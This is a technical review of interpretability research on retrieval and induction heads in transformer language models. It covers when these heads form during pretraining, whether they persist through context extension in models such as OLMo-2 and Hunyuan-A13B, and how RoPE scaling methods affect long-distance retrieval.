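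The persistence result comes from a mild form of context extension. Fu and colleagues used only 5 billion tokens and a low, constant learning rate. Their dataset closely matched the mixture of text in Llama's original pretraining, so little apart from the longer sequences would have caused the model to change. Later studies have run a harder test by comparing heads before and after longer training. Meta's extension of Llama 3, for example, took about 160 times as many tokens.

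## When during pretraining do retrieval heads appear?

Wu and colleagues describe retrieval heads as a consequence of large-scale pretraining, but they examined Llama 2 7B only after its pretraining had ended, so their results don't show when the heads appeared. Bayram counted retrieval heads in checkpoints released from OLMo-2-7B's pretraining. The earliest checkpoint he studied, after 84 billion training tokens, already had about 100. The count stayed near 100 until roughly 2,014 billion tokens and then rose to between 300 and 449. Research on related heads supports the early appearance. The later rise is doubtful, partly because Bayram counts only 81 to 95 retrieval heads in the finished model.

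### Why short sequences can teach copying

Copying helps a model predict the next token whenever a text repeats itself, and most texts do so within a few hundred words. Olsson and colleagues illustrate this with the opening of the first Harry Potter book, comparing a model's predictions just before and just after its induction heads formed. Afterwards, the model was much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", a name that had already occurred several times. Copying usually helped, but it made the model worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had come after "Mrs" both times before.

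A sequence of 4,096 tokens contains many such opportunities, including repeated names, technical terms, quotations and program variables. Each time, a head that attends to the earlier occurrence improves the prediction, so training strengthens that head.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tested how much repetition in the training text induction heads need to form. They trained small two-layer models on web text in sequences of 4 to 2,048 tokens. Induction heads formed in the models trained on sequences longer than 16 tokens, but not in the others. Very short sequences rarely contain the same pair of tokens twice, so either the length or the lack of repetition could have been the cause. To separate the two, they kept the length constant and chose text in which only 30% of the sequences contained a repeated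 pair, and again no induction heads formed. Repetition therefore seems to matter more than length, and sequences of a few thousand tokens contain plenty of it.

### How early and how suddenly induction heads form

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and scored every head for prefix matching. The score is measured on a random sequence that repeats, and is the average attention a head gives from each repeated token to the token that followed it the first time. A head that always puts its full attention there scores 1.

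They also measured how much the model as a whole benefits from earlier text. Their in-context learning score compares the model's loss at the 500th token of a sequence with its loss at the 50th. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token, so a lower loss means a better prediction.

Both measures changed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed, and the advantage at the 500th token over the 50th grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. The model now typically gave the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability of the correct 50th token (*e*^0.4 ≈ 1.5), up from less than 1.2 times. The advantage then stayed roughly constant for the rest of training.

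For the large models, this window covers only the first 1% to 2% of training. Olsson and colleagues had just 15 checkpoints of each large model, so the evidence for an abrupt change is weaker for them than for the small models.

Models with a single layer never developed induction heads, which normally need a second head in an earlier layer to supply information about the previous token. When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each key could include this information directly, one-layer models also improved at using earlier text, and deeper models did so sooner. Copying is therefore probably delayed in ordinary models partly because two cooperating heads have to form first.

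Aoyama and colleagues found that the timing depends mainly on how much text the model processes per update:

*N* = *e*^13.26 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38

Here *N* is the number of training tokens at which induction heads start to form, *B* is the number of sequences per update and *C* is the number of tokens per sequence. The formula fits models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. If the number of tokens per update (*B* × *C*) stays constant, *N* is proportional to *C*^−0.25. Induction heads would then start to form after only about 40% more training tokens if sequences were cut from 2,048 to 512 tokens.

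*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that OLMo-2-7B was trained on 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens per update, or 4.2 million tokens. For these settings, the formula predicts that induction heads start to form after about 1.1 billion tokens. This extrapolates slightly, because the formula was fitted to models trained on up to 2 million tokens per update. The learning rate was also still rising from zero at that point, which might have delayed the heads. But it reached its peak after 8.4 billion tokens, a tenth of the way to Bayram's first checkpoint, so induction heads had almost certainly formed long before Bayram's measurements began.

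### Why copying appears suddenly

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) explains the suddenness with a simple artificial task. The model receives a sequence of random vectors and must learn both which one to attend to and how to calculate the answer from it.

At first, the model spreads its attention evenly, so in a sequence of 512 vectors the relevant one has a weight of 1/512. It contributes almost nothing to the output, so the model learns very slowly how to use it. Until the model has partly learned this, attending more to the relevant vector hardly improves the answer. After that, getting better at using the vector helps the model learn to attend to it, and attending to it more helps the model learn to use it. The loss therefore stays almost flat for a long time and then drops sharply.

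Zucchet and colleagues show that the length of the flat period is roughly proportional to

*T* × √*d* / *r*

where *T* is the number of vectors in the sequence, *d* is the number of values in each vector and *r* is the number of times the relevant vector appears. Doubling the length of the sequence doubles the wait, unless the relevant vector also appears twice as often.

Zucchet and colleagues found a similar pattern when small transformers had to memorise pairs of tokens from the input and complete one of them, a task that models usually solve with an induction head. Doubling the number of pairs made the wait before the models learned the task almost five times as long. The researchers suspect that the number of pairs has such a strong effect because two layers have to learn at the same time where to attend. Repeating the relevant pair within the sequence made learning up to four times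 as fast.

In an even simpler model, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) traces the sudden drop in loss to three of 19 adjustable quantities. Together, these three make up an induction head. Training only them, with the others switched off, gave almost the same result and was slightly faster.

These results suggest that heads could start learning to copy more easily on short sequences, where they have fewer wrong tokens to choose from. But in experiments on real text, Aoyama and colleagues found that longer sequences produced stronger induction heads in fewer updates. Longer stretches of ordinary text contain more repetition and give each update more predictions to learn from, whereas researchers can lengthen a sequence in the artificial tasks without adding any repetition. Neither group ran needle tests, so their results show how copying can start on short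 sequences but not when a head begins to find the answer to a question.

### Evidence that some retrieval heads form early

Walsh and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B on sequences of 4,096 tokens throughout the main stage of pretraining, which covered 3.9 trillion tokens. Bayram's 45 checkpoints all come from this stage, so any retrieval heads in them formed during short-context pretraining. Walsh and colleagues had also removed documents with long runs of repeated text to keep training stable, so the training text didn't contain extreme repetition.

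Bayram concludes that retrieval heads are absent at the start of training, but the study's earliest checkpoint is at 84 billion tokens. The roughly 100 retrieval heads found there could have formed at any time before that.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tests slightly earlier checkpoints from the same training run, but it studies copying in general rather than retrieval heads. It uses prompts in which either two labels appear twice each or four labels appear once each. At the earliest checkpoint tested, after 42 billion tokens, OLMo-2-7B already predicted a repeated label when the prompt contained one. A smaller version with 1 billion parameters did so after 21 billion tokens. Disabling 16 heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token removed this preference. In the smaller model, the repeated label went from a lead of 0.11 to a deficit of 1.96.

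The smaller model took longer to learn when not to copy. When no label was repeated, it still produced one in 60% to 73% of cases at the first three checkpoints, but in only 3% to 17% at the last three. The change came between 315 and 839 billion tokens. The ability to find a label by its item's class developed last. This ability is closer to what a needle test requires, because the model has to use the meaning of the question to select what to copy.

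In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied name-mover heads, another relative of retrieval heads. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a name-mover head attends to "Mary" and copies the name. It is more selective than a plain induction head because it picks out one of two names in the text, but the distance is only about a dozen words. The study covered 300 billion tokens of training in the Pythia models, each of which has 154 public checkpoints.

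The next table compares the dates. Only the last two rows concern retrieval heads.

| What the study measured | Models | When it was present, in training tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Transformers of many sizes | From 2.5–5 billion | Olsson and colleagues |
| Induction heads | Most Pythia models | From soon after 2 billion | Tigges and colleagues |
| Name-mover heads | Pythia | From 2–8 billion | Tigges and colleagues |
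| Copying of a repeated label | OLMo-2 7B | By 42 billion | *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* |
| Retrieval heads, argmax proxy | OLMo-2 7B | By 84 billion | Bayram |
| Retrieval heads, retrieval score | Models with 0.6 billion parameters | By 100 billion | *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* |

The dates in the last three rows are upper limits, because the studies tested no earlier checkpoints. Copying that requires choosing between candidates can develop within the first 10 billion tokens, at least over short distances. Retrieval heads might form about as early, but confirming this would require needle tests on much earlier checkpoints.

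### The late rise in OLMo-2

The number of retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B stayed near 100 for about half of the training stage, then rose about 3.5-fold. Bayram calls this an abrupt onset that resembles a phase transition. "Abrupt" is relative here, since the checkpoints are 84 billion tokens apart, more than 30 times the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form.

| Checkpoint | Retrieval heads |
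|---|---|
| 84 to about 2,014 billion tokens | About 100 |
| Most later checkpoints, up to 3,859 billion tokens | 300–449 |
| One later checkpoint, at about 2,940 billion tokens | 112 |
| Released model | 81–95 |

Nothing in the training schedule obviously explains why the number of retrieval heads rose. Walsh and colleagues list a single sequence length, batch size and data mixture for the whole stage. The learning rate was falling smoothly and, by their schedule, was at about two-thirds of its peak at the time of the rise.

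Bayram also reports that the model's query matrices shrank as the number of retrieval heads rose, with a correlation of −0.75, but makes no claim about which change came first. The correlation may mean little. OLMo-2 rescales its queries to a standard size before comparing them with the keys, so shrinking a query matrix evenly wouldn't change where the heads attend. Any two quantities that drift during training also tend to correlate, whether or not one affects the other.

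Part of the rise could come from the 0.1 threshold. Bayram notes that most heads in OLMo-2 show some sign of retrieval, so a modest increase in their scores could lift hundreds over the threshold at once. The argmax proxy also counts heads that attend to the needle without copying it. Bayram doesn't report needle-test accuracy for these checkpoints or mask any of their heads, so it is unclear whether the model got better at retrieval when the count rose.

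The single low count at 2,940 billion tokens is another reason for caution. Bayram treats it as a temporary dip and dates the rise with a method that ignores it. If the counts reflect what the heads do, about 200 or more heads stopped retrieving and started again within about 170 billion tokens. A problem with that checkpoint or its test run seems at least as likely.

The finished model's count of 81 to 95 is an even larger problem, because it is slightly below the level before the rise. The paper doesn't mention this gap. Bayram lists the number of heads detected in the other experiments but not at the 45 checkpoints, and the table of settings gives only the interval between checkpoints. According to the main text, Bayram repeated the full detection procedure at each checkpoint, which would rule out different settings as the cause of the gap.

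The released model did go through more training. Walsh and colleagues made three copies of the model at the end of the main stage and trained each on 50 billion tokens of selected text, in a different order for each copy, while lowering the learning rate to zero. They then averaged the three sets of weights. The extra training might have reduced the number of retrieval heads, but 50 billion tokens is only about 1.3% of what the model had already processed. It would be surprising if so little training removed more than two-thirds of them. Bayram may also have run the two tests differently, despite the description in the main text.

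Running the same detector and settings on the last main-stage checkpoint, the three copies and the released model would show where the number of retrieval heads falls. Masking the heads that appeared after 2,014 billion tokens would show whether they contribute to retrieval.

The study has other limits, most of which Bayram acknowledges. It is a preprint by one author, and no one else has reproduced the results. Bayram also loaded the checkpoints with 8-bit weights and checked how this affected the results only in the released model, where the effect was small.

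All the checkpoints also come from one training run, and another run might have produced the rise at a different time or not at all. The timing of simpler heads seems fairly reproducible. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compares 14-million-parameter Pythia models that started from different random weights. Heads that attend to the previous token emerged at roughly the same checkpoints in each. Aoyama and colleagues likewise found little variation between three random starts. Neither result is strong evidence about a change that comes two trillion tokens into training.

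For now, the evidence for early retrieval heads is much better than for the late rise. Even if the rise is real, it would mean the model gained more retrieval heads, or weak ones grew stronger, long after the first had formed.

### Do individual heads keep their roles?

Bayram reports how many retrieval heads each checkpoint has but not which ones they are, so the evidence on this comes from related heads.

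Tigges and colleagues tracked up to five of the strongest heads of each type in the Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Head 4-6 became a name-mover head after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model continued to choose the right name. Similarly, late in training, head 5-9 lost its function of continuing sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" just as head 11-0 gained more of it.

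Tigges and colleagues divided the method that the model used into steps and measured how much each step contributed to the answer at different checkpoints. The method stayed much the same in models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with each step's contribution remaining fairly stable even when the heads behind it changed. The larger models tended to keep the same heads for longer, although some had substantial changes late in training.

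Some heads help only until a better mechanism develops. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) examines a two-layer model in which first-layer heads contributed directly to the answers early in training. By the end of training, removing this direct contribution lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, because induction heads in the second layer produced the answers.

A group of heads' effect on the output can also change during training. In early checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, disabling the heads that attend to repeated tokens made the model more likely to produce a label when none was repeated. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* reports that disabling them in the fully trained model made this less likely.

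If retrieval heads behave like these, a list from an early pretraining checkpoint could be out of date by the end of pretraining, even if the model retrieves equally well at both points. Turnover may be smaller in models with billions of parameters, since the clearest cases of one head replacing another come from a model with only 160 million. Turnover also seems to slow later, since most of the top retrieval heads in *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* stayed the same during long-context training.

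## Do the same heads remain after training on longer sequences?

Most of them do. Two studies from 2026 detected retrieval heads before and after context extension and matched them by layer and index. In both, most of the original heads still ranked or scored as retrieval heads afterwards. Neither study masked the original heads in the extended model, so it is less certain that the model still depends on them.

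### Small models extended from 4K to 256K

Seiya Tokui and two colleagues at the Japanese company Preferred Networks ran the closest test of both parts of Wu and colleagues' claim in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*. They trained 0.6-billion-parameter models from scratch, so they knew that no model had seen a sequence longer than 4,096 tokens before its context was extended.

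Pretraining used 100 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096 tokens. Continual pretraining then used 8 billion tokens in sequences of 262,144, which is 64 times as long, with the same proportions of web text, code and instruction data. Both stages used about 4.2 million tokens per update, so pretraining took about 24,000 updates and the extension about 1,900. The learning rate during the extension was half the pretraining maximum.

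Tokui and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model retrieves better with many narrow heads or a few wide ones. They compared three designs of the same size, with query and key vectors of 128, 256 or 512 dimensions per head, and trained each design three times.

Tokui and colleagues counted retrieval heads only in the 6 of 24 layers that use full attention. The other 18 use sliding-window attention, in which a head can attend only to the last 512 tokens and can't reach a needle further back. The researchers ran single-needle tests from RULER, a set of 13 synthetic long-context tasks, and applied the original retrieval score with its threshold of 0.1. The table gives averages over three runs.

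| Numbers per query | Full-attention heads | Retrieval heads before | Retrieval heads after | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 96 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
| 256 | 48 | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.00 |
| 512 | 24 | 5.00 | 6.33 | 5.00 |

An appendix to the study lists the counts for each run, and readers can use them to calculate how many heads each model lost and gained.

| Numbers per query | Run | Before | After | Kept | Lost | Added |
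|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 128 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 128 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 256 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 512 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 512 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 512 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 52 | 65 | 51 | 1 | 14 |

The models kept 51 of their 52 retrieval heads after training on longer sequences. If each model's later retrieval heads had been picked at random, only about 9 or 10 of the original 52 would have been among them. The one head lost was in a model that had nine retrieval heads both before and after, so comparing counts alone would have missed the change.

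The number of added heads varied much more. Six of the 14 appeared in a single run, while another run of the same design gained only one. The study doesn't report how close any of these heads were to the threshold, so some may have changed only slightly.

### How far these counts can be trusted

Tokui and colleagues helped the 4K checkpoints in the tests by multiplying each query by a factor that grows slowly with its position in the text. This concentrates attention without changing the model's weights. The factor is about 1.09 at token 4,096 and 1.5 at token 262,144. They didn't use this scaling after the extension.

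The "before" column therefore counts the heads that could retrieve with scaled attention. The study doesn't report how many would have passed the threshold without the scaling. If there were fewer, a comparison without scaling would have shown more added heads, even though some of them could already retrieve once attention was scaled. The scaling is less of a problem for the finding that heads persist. The models lost only one head, and any extra heads that scaling brought over the threshold at the start would have given them more to lose.

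The extension also changed less than usual, because the position encoding stayed the same. These models rotate only 64 of the numbers in each query and key, using a RoPE base that needed no adjustment for longer texts. Most developers raise the base, which changes how heads match queries and keys before any further training. A head might be more likely to lose its role when the base is raised.

The sample is also small. If each head had the same independent chance of being lost, one loss among 52 would be compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 10%. Tokui and colleagues also trained models with 3 billion parameters, but they made the before-and-after comparison only for the models with 0.6 billion.

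### A large model extended from 32K to 64K

*Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, by Yupu Liang and colleagues at Tencent, studies a much larger model, Hunyuan-A13B, which uses 13 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token. The team trained it on another 200 billion tokens, 40 times as many as Fu and colleagues used to extend Llama 2 7B. Three-quarters of the training data came from documents longer than 32,000 tokens. Liang and colleagues also raised the RoPE base from 500,000 to 2 million.

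They calculated the original retrieval score at six checkpoints, using single-needle questions from the LongBio benchmark, and compared each checkpoint's 30 highest-scoring heads with the previous checkpoint's. The correlations in the table use the ranks of all 1,024 heads.

| Training tokens | Top-30 heads in common | Spearman's coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 billion | 24 | 0.73 |
| 20 to 50 billion | 29 | 0.92 |
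| 50 to 100 billion | 28 | 0.92 |
| 100 to 150 billion | 28 | 0.88 |
| 150 to 200 billion | 28 | 0.89 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that pretraining largely determines which heads retrieve. However, the model could already handle 32,000 tokens when the experiment began, and they didn't examine an earlier checkpoint with a shorter context. The heads could therefore have formed, or moved, while the model was learning to handle that length. The study is good evidence that retrieval heads persist through a further extension, but it can't show that they originate in short-context pretraining.

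The extension also only doubled the context length. Tokui and colleagues tested a larger increase, and Liang and colleagues tested the heads after more training.

### How many of the first 30 heads survived?

Each overlap in the table compares neighbouring checkpoints, and Liang and colleagues don't report the overlap between the first and the last. The figures do set a minimum. Six heads left the list in the first interval, one in the second and two in each of the other three, which makes 13 departures. Even if all 13 were heads from the original list and none returned,

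30 − (6 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2) = 17

of the original heads would still be on the final list. The true number could be anywhere from 17 to 30, because later departures may have been heads that joined after the start, and heads that left may have come back. If departures were random and permanent, about 19 of the original heads would remain. The actual figure is probably higher, since heads near the cut-off are the most likely to drop out and return. Two random lists would share only about one head, so even 17 would be strong evidence of persistence.

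A head can leave the top 30 without getting worse at retrieval, because it drops out whenever enough others overtake it, even if its own score has risen. This is quite possible here, since the average score of the original retrieval heads increased during training. The overlap therefore sets a limit on how many heads left the top 30, but doesn't show whether any of them stopped doing retrieval.

More heads changed in the first interval than in any other, although it was the shortest. The higher RoPE base may have contributed, since it took effect at the start of this training. The starting checkpoint also did worse on needle tests than the later ones, which scored nearly 100% after 20 billion tokens and 100% beyond 50 billion. The starting checkpoint's retrieval scores are therefore probably less precise, which could account for part of the apparent change.

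### How much do the lists differ without any training?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, measured how much the list of retrieval heads varies between tests of the same checkpoint, in models that process text and images. They selected the top 5% of heads by a version of Zhang and colleagues' query-focused score. When they repeated the selection with different test examples, the lists for text retrieval were on average 95% the same in Qwen3-VL-8B and 92% in Gemma3-12B.

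An overlap of 28 out of 30 is 93%, so the later changes in Hunyuan-A13B are about as large as expected from choosing different examples. Those changes may therefore not reflect any change in the heads, though the comparison is rough because the models and scoring rules differ. The 80% overlap in the first interval is harder to explain this way.

Text length makes a larger difference. Li and colleagues compared the heads they identified in the same trained model using texts of 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. Averaged over six models, only 71% of the text-retrieval heads were the same. A researcher who tested a short-context checkpoint on short texts and its extended version on long ones could therefore find that more than a quarter of the heads were different, even if training had not altered any of them.

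Li and colleagues also compared models before and after other kinds of training. Qwen3-VL-8B shares 46 of its top 58 text-retrieval heads with Qwen3-8B, the text-only model it builds on. Two random lists would share about three. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma3-12B shares 34 of its top 39 with the base model. These results support the idea that retrieval heads tend to persist, but neither comparison isolates the effect of context extension.

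*Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) compares models extended on real data with models extended on synthetic data, rather than comparing extended models with the short-context original.

### Heads kept, added and lost

The two 2026 studies and Wu and colleagues' comparison differ in how much they reveal about which heads a model kept, added or lost.

| Model | Extension | Kept | Added | Lost |
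|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models with 0.6 billion parameters | 4K to 256K | 51 of 52 | 14 | 1 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 32K to 64K | At least 17 of the top 30 | Number above the threshold rose | Up to 13 left the top 30 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4K to 80K | Probably most of the strongest | Not reported | Not reported |

The Llama 2 7B entry is based on the 0.84 correlation that Wu and colleagues reported, which mostly reflects the strongest heads. The increase in retrieval heads for Hunyuan-A13B is a net figure, so some of the original retrieval heads could have been lost.

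Only the results for the small models distinguish all three outcomes. They fit a pattern in which almost all the old retrieval heads remain and some other heads become retrieval heads. After the extension, 51 of the 65 retrieval heads (78%) were old ones. A list from the short-context checkpoint would still have been almost entirely correct, but would have missed about a fifth of the extended models' retrieval heads.

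### Models with very low retrieval scores

One set of results fits less well with the idea that retrieval heads form early and persist. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models of about 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens each, using sequences of either 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. They then extended each model's context to 64K by training it on another 10 billion tokens. The models differed in details of their attention layers but were trained on the same data in the same order.

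Bertsch and colleagues looked for retrieval heads in cases where a model had reproduced the needle, and found very low scores in all the models. They suggest that the models may be too weak for reliable detection, or that some other mechanism handles long contexts this early in training.

Weakness alone doesn't seem to be enough to explain this. Tokui and colleagues found retrieval heads in much smaller models after 100 billion tokens, and Bayram, using a proxy measure, found about 100 in OLMo-2-7B after 84 billion. The 26 models could also retrieve to some extent, scoring between 44.7 and 67.7 out of 100 on RULER at 32K.

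The scoring rule may explain more. Bertsch and colleagues describe measuring how much attention each head gave to the needle while the model was answering. The original retrieval score depends only on where the largest weight falls. A head that gives 8% of its attention to the right token and less than 1% to every other token would therefore score high under the original rule but low when scored by amount of attention. Applying the original rule to the same models would show whether they really lack retrieval heads.

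### Masking the original heads in the extended model

No published study seems to have identified retrieval heads in a short-context checkpoint and then masked those same heads in its extended version. Wu and colleagues masked heads they had found in the extended model. Tokui and colleagues counted heads without masking them, and Liang and colleagues left interventions on the heads to future work.

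Such a test would be stronger evidence than an overlap because the retrieval score doesn't measure what a head passes on. Further training could change the matrices that produce the head's output while its attention stayed on the needle, so it would contribute less to the answer but keep the same score. Other heads could also take over enough of its work that the model could answer without it. In either case, the head would still count towards the overlap.

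Li and colleagues came closest to this test. They found the top 58 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B using texts of 8,000 tokens, then masked them while the model worked on texts of 100,000 to 131,000 tokens. Accuracy fell from 100% to 9.1% on text questions and from 55% to zero on image questions. Masking the heads found at 128,000 tokens also reduced accuracy to zero on texts of 8,000 to 35,000 tokens.

Although the lists of heads for short and long texts often differ by more than a quarter, masking either list almost completely prevented retrieval at the other length. The heads that retrieve over short distances are therefore also necessary over long ones, at least in this model. The result also suggests that lists that only partly overlap can be more similar in practice than they seem. But Li and colleagues tested one trained model at different text lengths, so the experiment can't show whether heads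 from an earlier checkpoint keep their function through context extension.

Their control results depended on which layers the masked heads came from. On the image questions, masking 58 random heads lowered accuracy from 55% to 36%. When the random heads came from the same layers as the retrieval heads, accuracy fell to 23%. So some of the damage from masking comes from disturbing those layers, although masking the retrieval heads lowered accuracy much more.

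The first run of Tokui and colleagues' narrowest design would be a useful case for the missing test. That model had three retrieval heads before its extension and nine afterwards, including all three original ones. A researcher could mask the three original heads, the six added heads and all nine in turn, with equal numbers of other heads from the same layers as controls. Each outcome would have a different interpretation:

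- If masking the three original heads stopped retrieval, the extended model would still depend on them.
- If masking only the six added heads stopped it, most of the work would have moved to new heads, even though the overlap shows that every old head stayed.
- If retrieval stopped only when all nine were masked, the old and new heads could substitute for each other.

The researcher would also need to mask the three heads in the 4K checkpoint to check that the model originally depended on them. Running the tests on texts both shorter and longer than 4,096 tokens would show whether the model still relied on the old heads for short texts while using the new ones for long texts.

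This test could use Llama 2 7B and its 80K version, which are both public. Bertsch and colleagues also released 38 checkpoints for each of their 26 models, covering pretraining and extension. These would allow the same test across many variants of the attention layers, if the original retrieval score identifies enough heads in them to mask.

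## How can a head trained on short sequences work over long distances?

A head that retrieves within 4,096 tokens won't automatically work across 80,000. The greater distance rotates its queries and keys to angles that never occurred in training, and many more tokens compete with the needle for attention. Developers can counter these problems by slowing the rotation and scaling up the attention scores. Neither change alters the matrices that produce a head's queries, keys and values, so an existing head can in principle work over the new distance without further training.

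### Unfamiliar angles

RoPE divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats every pair as an arrow on a flat surface. At position *m*, it turns the arrow of pair *i* through an angle of *m*θᵢ:

(*x*, *y*) → (*x* cos *m*θᵢ − *y* sin *m*θᵢ, *x* sin *m*θᵢ + *y* cos *m*θᵢ)

θᵢ = *b*^(−2*i*/*d*)

Here *b* is the RoPE base, *d* is the number of dimensions in the head, and *i* runs from 0 to *d*/2 − 1. A head with 128 dimensions has 64 pairs. Pair 0 turns by 1 radian (57 degrees) per token, and each later pair turns more slowly than the one before.

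When a head compares a query at position *m* with a key at position *n*, pair *i* contributes

|*q*ᵢ| × |*k*ᵢ| × cos(φᵢ + (*m* − *n*)θᵢ)

to the score, where |*q*ᵢ| and |*k*ᵢ| are the lengths of the two arrows and φᵢ is the angle between them before rotation. The rotation therefore depends only on the distance between the tokens. Arrows that point the same way raise the score, arrows at right angles add nothing, and arrows that point in opposite directions lower it.

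With a base of 10,000, the slowest pair turns by 10,000^(−126/128) ≈ 0.000115 radians per token. In pretraining on 4,096-token sequences, this pair turns by at most about 0.47 radians. At 80,000 tokens, the length at which Fu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, the angle is about 9.2 radians, or nearly one and a half turns. The table shows the effect on a query and key whose arrows line up perfectly before rotation.

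| RoPE base | Distance in tokens | Angle of the slowest pair | Its contribution, as a share of the maximum | Pairs that turn less than a quarter circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,096 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 80,000 | 9.2 | −0.98 | 0 |
| 500,000 | 80,000 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 11 |

If the base were left unchanged, a match that raised the needle's score in training would lower it at a distance of 80,000 tokens. Raising the base to 500,000 brings the angle back inside the trained range, so the match adds almost its full amount to the score.

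The 46 fastest of the 64 pairs don't have this problem because they complete at least one turn within 4,096 tokens, and so pass through every angle during training. The other 18 reach new angles on longer texts, which can make the whole model's predictions much worse. According to *E^2-LLM* (2024), running a model well beyond its training length with no adjustment can push its perplexity above 1,000, about as bad as guessing among 1,000 equally likely tokens.

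### Three ways to slow the rotation

Position interpolation, the simplest repair, scales the new positions down to fit the old range. If *L* is the training length and *L′* the new one, the model treats position *m* as *mL*/*L′*. Going from 4,096 to 80,000 tokens divides every position by about 19.5, so the slowest pair turns by 0.47 radians over 80,000 tokens, as it did over 4,096 in training. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation* (2023) extended LLaMA models from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens this way. The models needed some further training, a few billion tokens according to *YaRN* (2023).

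Interpolation also slows the fast pairs, which didn't need it. In pair 0, the angle between neighbouring tokens falls from 1 radian to 0.05. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdaRoPE* that a head that attends to the previous token may then drift to tokens further back. Induction heads rely on such previous-token heads, so interpolation could impair copying even if it left the copying heads intact.

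Raising the base slows the later pairs more than the earlier ones. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the version known as NTK-aware scaling. For an extension by a factor of *s*, and counting pairs from 0, it is

new speed = θᵢ × *s*^(−2*i*/(*d* − 2))

Pair 0 keeps its speed because its exponent is zero, while the slowest pair slows by the full factor *s* because its exponent is −1. For 80,000 tokens, this amounts to raising the base from 10,000 to about 205,000. Even a base of 500,000 leaves three of the 18 vulnerable pairs outside their trained range at 80,000 tokens, though by less than a fifth.

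YaRN treats the pairs according to how many turns they completed in training. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) gives the limits used for Llama models, which need not suit others:

- A pair that completed less than one turn slows by the full factor *s*.
- A pair that completed more than 32 turns keeps its speed.
- A pair in between gets a weighted average of the two speeds, with more weight on the original speed the more turns it completed.

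In a model with a base of 10,000, 128-dimensional heads and a training length of 4,096, YaRN leaves 21 pairs unchanged, slows 25 partially and slows 18 fully. These 18 are the pairs that would otherwise reach new angles. Some developers combine YaRN with a raised base. The survey lists both for Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, YaRN alone for DeepSeek-V3, and a raised base alone for Hunyuan-Large.

### Which dimensions do retrieval heads use?

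These repairs would do little for retrieval if retrieval heads relied mainly on the fast pairs. Chiang and Yogatama (2025) argued in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* that heads can't rely on them. Over long distances, a fast pair might be at any angle when the query is compared with the needle's key, so the model can't make it contribute positively every time. In a small artificial retrieval task, a head trained with RoPE learned to give its fast dimensions little weight, while one trained without RoPE showed no such pattern.

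They then tested three trained models on questions with 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. They selected heads that attended strongly from the question and answer to the documents, and masked 32 of the 128 dimensions in each head. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, averaged over three answer positions.

| Model | No dimensions masked | 32 fast dimensions masked | 32 slow dimensions masked |
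|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1 | 53.4 | 15.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 56.7 | 56.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.7 | 56.5 | 0.6 |

Distance mattered in two of the models. When Chiang and Yogatama masked only 16 slow dimensions in Llama, accuracy fell from 60% to 14% if the answer was in the first document, but didn't fall if it was in the last, right before the question. The pattern was the same but weaker in OLMo-2. In Qwen, accuracy fell to about 20% wherever the answer was.

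The experiment did not compare the results with random dimensions or other heads. Bayram added both comparisons and sorted the dimensions by their actual speed, because these models don't store them in that order. He zeroed dimensions in OLMo-2's 30 strongest retrieval heads at once and ran 200 needle tests at 4,096 tokens.

| Dimensions zeroed per head, out of 128 | Accuracy, slowest dimensions | Accuracy, random dimensions |
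|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.070 | 0.375 |

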